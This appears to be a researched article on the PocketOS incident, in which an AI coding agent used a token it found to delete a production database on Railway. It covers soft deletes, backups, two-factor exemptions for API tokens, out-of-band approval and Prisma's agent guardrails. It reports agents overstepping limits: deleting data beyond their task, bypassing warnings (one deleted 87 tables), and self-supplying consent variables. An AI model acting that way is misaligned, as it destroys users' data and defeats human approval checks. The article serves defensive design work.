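Some controls protect data no matter who sends a valid token. A service can require the account owner's approval before it destroys data, delay permanent deletion, or keep a copy that the token cannot reach. On 24 April, Railway's API deleted PocketOS's data without requiring approval or delaying the deletion, but Railway still had a copy that the agent's request had not destroyed.

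### The 48-hour window

A soft delete hides data immediately but destroys it only after a set period. Railway introduced soft deletes for volumes on 22 August 2025, eight months before the PocketOS deletion. Until then, every volume deletion on the platform was permanent. Railway's *Changelog #0252* (2025) cites human mistakes, such as moving too fast or selecting the wrong environment, as the reason for the change.

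A Railway employee told sungkhum that the API's `volumeDelete` mutation took a different path from deletions in the dashboard. The mutation had no such delay. Abdelwahab calls it a "legacy endpoint" and says deployment scripts relied on the API to do whatever an authenticated program requested. That explains why the API did not ask for confirmation, but not why it destroyed data immediately, since a script that deletes a volume would normally work just as well if Railway kept the hidden data for two more days.

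After the incident, Railway gave the mutation the same 48 hours and also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had made a similar change in November 2025. According to its *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025), customers set the retention period. Recovering a soft-deleted volume also loses less data than restoring a backup, because the volume comes back as it was at deletion rather than at the last snapshot.

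Railway's two-day window for restoring a deleted volume is short. If a volume is deleted on a Friday afternoon, the window closes on Sunday afternoon, before many companies are back at work. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, but a company might not notice if it lost an archive that nobody opens. Railway emails the customer a link for restoring the volume, which helps if someone reads it in time, but the database stays offline until someone restores it.

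The delayed-deletion window doesn't cover every way of losing a volume's contents. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported accidentally replacing a production database volume on 7 May, after Railway had changed the API. The reply on Railway's forum was that the customer could restore a deleted volume through the emailed link, but that there was "no path forward" if they had wiped it instead.

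### The dispute over the backups

Crane says Railway stored PocketOS's backups in the same volume as the data, so deleting the volume deleted both. He quotes a line from Railway's documentation, "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and argues that such copies are only snapshots, not backups.

Abdelwahab says that deleting the volume triggered a cascading delete, in which removing one record automatically removes the records that depend on it. This removed the records of the volume's backups, "making the backups look unavailable in the UI", which implies that the data still existed. He adds that Railway keeps its own off-site "disaster backups" for events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups.

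The two accounts are partly compatible. Crane had no backup he could restore from the dashboard, even if data remained on Railway's disks. Railway's *Backups* documentation page describes backups as incremental and copy-on-write, so a snapshot shares unchanged data with the volume and uses extra space only for the differences. This fits Crane's description of a copy in the same place as the original, but it doesn't show whether deleting a volume destroys its snapshots.

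Crane was right that customers should not rely on these backups to survive a deletion. Well before the incident, tlonny had raised the same worry in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, having often wiped test volumes and fearing they might wipe a production one by mistake. Shortly after the incident, a Railway employee wrote that the company was separating backups from volumes. In December, the documentation still included the warning Crane had quoted.

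### What restored the data

PocketOS first went back online with its three-month-old backup. Crane doesn't say where that copy was stored, but it evidently survived the deletion. Railway then recovered the current data.

Railway has not said clearly which copy it used to recover the data. Abdelwahab announces the recovery and later describes the disaster backups, but doesn't say that the data came from them. According to a reply to docrocket-mad in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the safeguard in the PocketOS case was a snapshot. The data therefore came either from an off-site disaster backup or from a snapshot that the cascading delete had hidden. Identity controls such as token scopes, agent accounts and audit trails played no known part in the recovery.

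PocketOS's rescue depended on Railway's staff, and Railway does not offer this for every kind of loss. Another customer, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help after an SQL command deleted a whole group of tables, including the business's bookings, customer records and financial records. Railway replied that the volume was intact, that the command was a valid user action, and that Railway could not reverse individual queries. docrocket-mad accepted this but objected that Railway's post about PocketOS had given the impression of broader protection.

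An agent with a database password could likewise empty every table, and the 48-hour window would never open.

### Copies that the token cannot reach

Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends three kinds of backup for PostgreSQL databases. Volume backups are scheduled snapshots. Point-in-time recovery continuously archives the database's log of changes, so a customer can restore the database to the moment just before a bad command from about the last four weeks. A logical dump is a complete export that the customer can store anywhere.

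| What happens | 48-hour soft delete | Volume backups | Dump stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the volume | Restores all the data, within 48 hours | Not reliable, by Railway's own advice | Restores the last dump |
| Someone wipes the volume | No help | Lost with the volume | Restores the last dump |
| An SQL command deletes the tables | No help | Restore the last snapshot | Restores the last dump |

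Railway writes that only off-site dumps survive the deletion of a volume or project. Yet its instructions for automating them start with creating a storage bucket "in your project". A Railway employee had given document8n better advice in *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, warning that a bucket in the same project is not a real backup if something takes down the whole project. At PocketOS, such a bucket would have survived the request the agent sent, but the account token could also have been used to delete it. The safest copy is in a different account, with a credential that is not on the agent's machine.

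document8n thought it excessive to pay for and monitor a second provider just to back up the first. The work is a real burden for a small company, but storage is cheap. At Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month, 14 daily dumps of 100 gigabytes each would cost $21 a month. With one dump a day, PocketOS would have lost at most about a day of data instead of three months.

Separate copies also protect against the provider's own actions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes an Australian fund with $124 billion in assets whose infrastructure Google Cloud deleted by mistake. Google's replication between regions did not stop the deletion, and the fund would have lost everything it stored on Google Cloud if it had not kept a backup at another company. In May 2026, Google Cloud took Railway itself offline by blocking its account.

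### A confirmation that an agent cannot complete

Backups limit the damage after a deletion, but Crane also demands that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the operation by text message, email or another separate channel.

Requiring someone to type the name fails his own test. It slows down a person who is about to click the wrong button, but an agent with an account token can look up the name and send it.

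Railway's command for deleting a volume accepts an optional two-factor code as a stronger check. This is the short number a person reads from a phone when logging in, and an agent normally cannot produce it. In *Two-factor Auth, Deploy Cancellation, and CLI Autocomplete* (2021), Railway promised that once a user turned on two-factor authentication, no destructive action could run without it.

According to a comment in the source code of Railway's command-line tool, "API tokens bypass 2FA on the backend", and a later version also exempts OAuth tokens. When Railway let administrators require two-factor authentication for a whole workspace in January 2026, it told customers that API tokens would keep working as before. Railway therefore already had the kind of confirmation Crane wanted, but the token his agent found did not trigger it.

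The exemption exists because programs call APIs, often at night with nobody watching, so there may be no user to ask. If the API returns a confirmation question to the program, an agent will answer it itself, so the question has to reach a person some other way.

### Approval through a separate channel

A standard for this has existed since 2021. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, describe how a program can ask for a person's consent on a different device from the one where the request began. Their examples include a shopper who approves a payment at a till by phone. With an agent, it would work like this:

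1. The agent's software asks an authorization server for a permission and identifies the person who can grant it.
2. The server immediately returns a reference number and contacts the person's phone.
3. The person logs in on the phone, reads the request, and agrees or refuses.
4. If the person agrees, the software receives a token, either by checking back with the server or by waiting for a notification.

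Vendors already offer this kind of approval for AI agents. *Asynchronous authorization*, from Okta's developer platform Auth0, recommends it for sensitive actions. *Out of Band, Just in time Auth for MCP*, a 2026 MCP Dev Summit presentation, gives an example in which an agent asks to read one named spreadsheet and the request expires after 15 minutes.

This flow alone would not have saved PocketOS's database, because it is a way to obtain a new token and the agent had found an existing one that could delete volumes. To prevent the deletion, Railway would have had to hold every `volumeDelete` request, regardless of the token used, until the owner approved it on a phone. That would stall scripts that clean up test databases overnight, so customers would need a way to exempt temporary environments in advance.

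The wording of the approval request matters as much as the channel. Under the standard, the program making the request can supply a short message to the approver. If the PocketOS agent believed it was deleting a staging volume, its message would have said so, and Crane might well have approved it. The service should instead write the description from its own records, stating which environment the volume belongs to and which database uses it. The request should not go to an email account or browser session that the agent can open.

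A service should keep approval requests rare by reserving them for actions that are hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of reversibility and assigns 536 agent tools to them, with rules that also consider the values passed to a tool. On recorded runs, a guard based on these classes required approval for the harmful action in all 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a specific action. A simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing caught 18. The guard added nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs, or about one per 134 runs.

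These results suggest that approval need not overwhelm users, but 29 attacks are a small sample. The classes are also open to dispute. A reviewer working with AI assistance approved ratings for 148 tools, and only 75 matched the researchers' own.

### Prisma's guardrail

Prisma makes software for defining and changing a database's structure. Its `prisma migrate reset` command, which erases a database and rebuilds it from scratch, is useful during development but disastrous in production. In August 2025, Prisma's command-line tool began to detect whether a coding agent had started it, according to *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More* (Burk, 2025). The tool recognises six popular agents, including Claude Code and Cursor.

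If an agent attempts a reset, the tool blocks it. According to *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database* (Sundarani, 2026), an error message then tells the agent to stop, explain to the user what it was about to do and why it could not be undone, and ask for consent. If the user agrees, the agent runs the command again with the consent in an environment variable.

The tool refuses to proceed without consent, but the agent can supply that consent itself by setting the variable without asking anyone. Sundarani tells developers to add a written rule against this. The tool cannot check whether a person consented, because it receives the answer through the agent rather than a separate channel. Still, the refusal gives an agent that has misread its task a clear explanation at the right moment, which may be enough in many cases.

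The guardrail covers only Prisma's own commands. An agent can still delete tables through an ordinary database program, and an agent that is not on Prisma's list may escape detection. The guardrail would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent sent its request directly to Railway.

Prisma has since decided that the guardrail is not enough. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that agents bypass warnings when doing so seems to serve their goal, and that error messages often include the option they need, such as `--force`. He cites an agent that responded to a warning about one change by deleting 87 tables. The next major version, Prisma 8, has no reset command. An agent can still make destructive changes by adding a `-y` option, but only those listed in the current plan.

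Leaving a command out of the tool is a stronger protection against accidents, since an agent then cannot run it. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with the database's password from connecting directly. To address this, Prisma plans to run changes on its own servers, so that neither the developer nor the agent needs permission to modify the production database.

### Guccione's objection to delayed deletion

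Darren Guccione of Keeper Security criticized Railway's new delay. In the statement Alger printed, he says safety was "retrofitted at the infrastructure layer" and should have been in the identity and access layer from the start.

He is right that it came late, because Railway had recognised the danger of instant deletion in August 2025 and left the API unchanged. He can also point out that a soft delete still takes the database offline, which a narrower token would have prevented.

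Guccione's claim about the layer is weaker. Access control separates the people and programs that may delete a volume from those that may not, but somebody must be able to delete volumes, and that person can make a mistake. An administrator who selects the wrong environment passes every identity check, as does a thief who has taken over the administrator's session. Delayed deletion helps in these cases because it does not depend on who sent the request or why. His proposals would not have helped the Australian fund, because its provider caused the deletion.

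Delayed deletion is also easier to introduce than narrower tokens. Railway protected every customer by changing one operation, including customers with old, overscoped tokens in forgotten files. Narrower tokens would protect only those who replaced their old ones.

The two approaches are compatible, and Guccione also asks for human approval of destructive operations. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed design for agent systems, treats reversibility as the defence against whatever gets past the earlier checks. For stored data, that defence is cheap and works whatever caused the damage. But much of what an agent does happens outside the system that could reverse it. *Parallax* gives sent emails and calls to other companies' services as examples, and recommends human approval for the irreversible ones. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, finds that few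 systems have any kind of rollback, and fewer still can undo outside effects such as payments.

### What a delay cannot undo

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences, not by whether a command has been reversed. Restoring PocketOS's volume recovered its records, but rental firms had already spent a Saturday without them. In the meantime, PocketOS had been taking bookings on a three-month-old copy, so somebody presumably had to merge those bookings with the recovered data.

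A refund can often reverse a payment, but it doesn't restore the lost time or the customer's trust. A message is harder to undo, because the recipient may read it before anyone retracts it. A service can hold payments and messages for a few minutes before sending them, but this only helps if someone catches the mistake during the delay.

Copied data is the clearest case, and an attacker copied data from Railway in October 2026. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker broke out of a customer's isolated build and took a credential that Railway intended only for building software. An internal scheduling system accepted it anyway, which let the attacker read secrets from other customers' builds. The attacker eventually obtained and decrypted stored values from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000.

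Soft deletes and backups could not have helped, because the customers still had their data and the attacker had a copy. Guccione's argument is much stronger here, because the credential worked in a system that should have refused it. Railway invalidated every user session and token, but it could not invalidate passwords and keys for other services. In *Railway's security incident*, Datta (2026) reports that some developers saw unexpected usage on their AI accounts. Datta also tells Prisma's customers to delete their old database credentials after creating new ones, because the stolen ones otherwise keep working.
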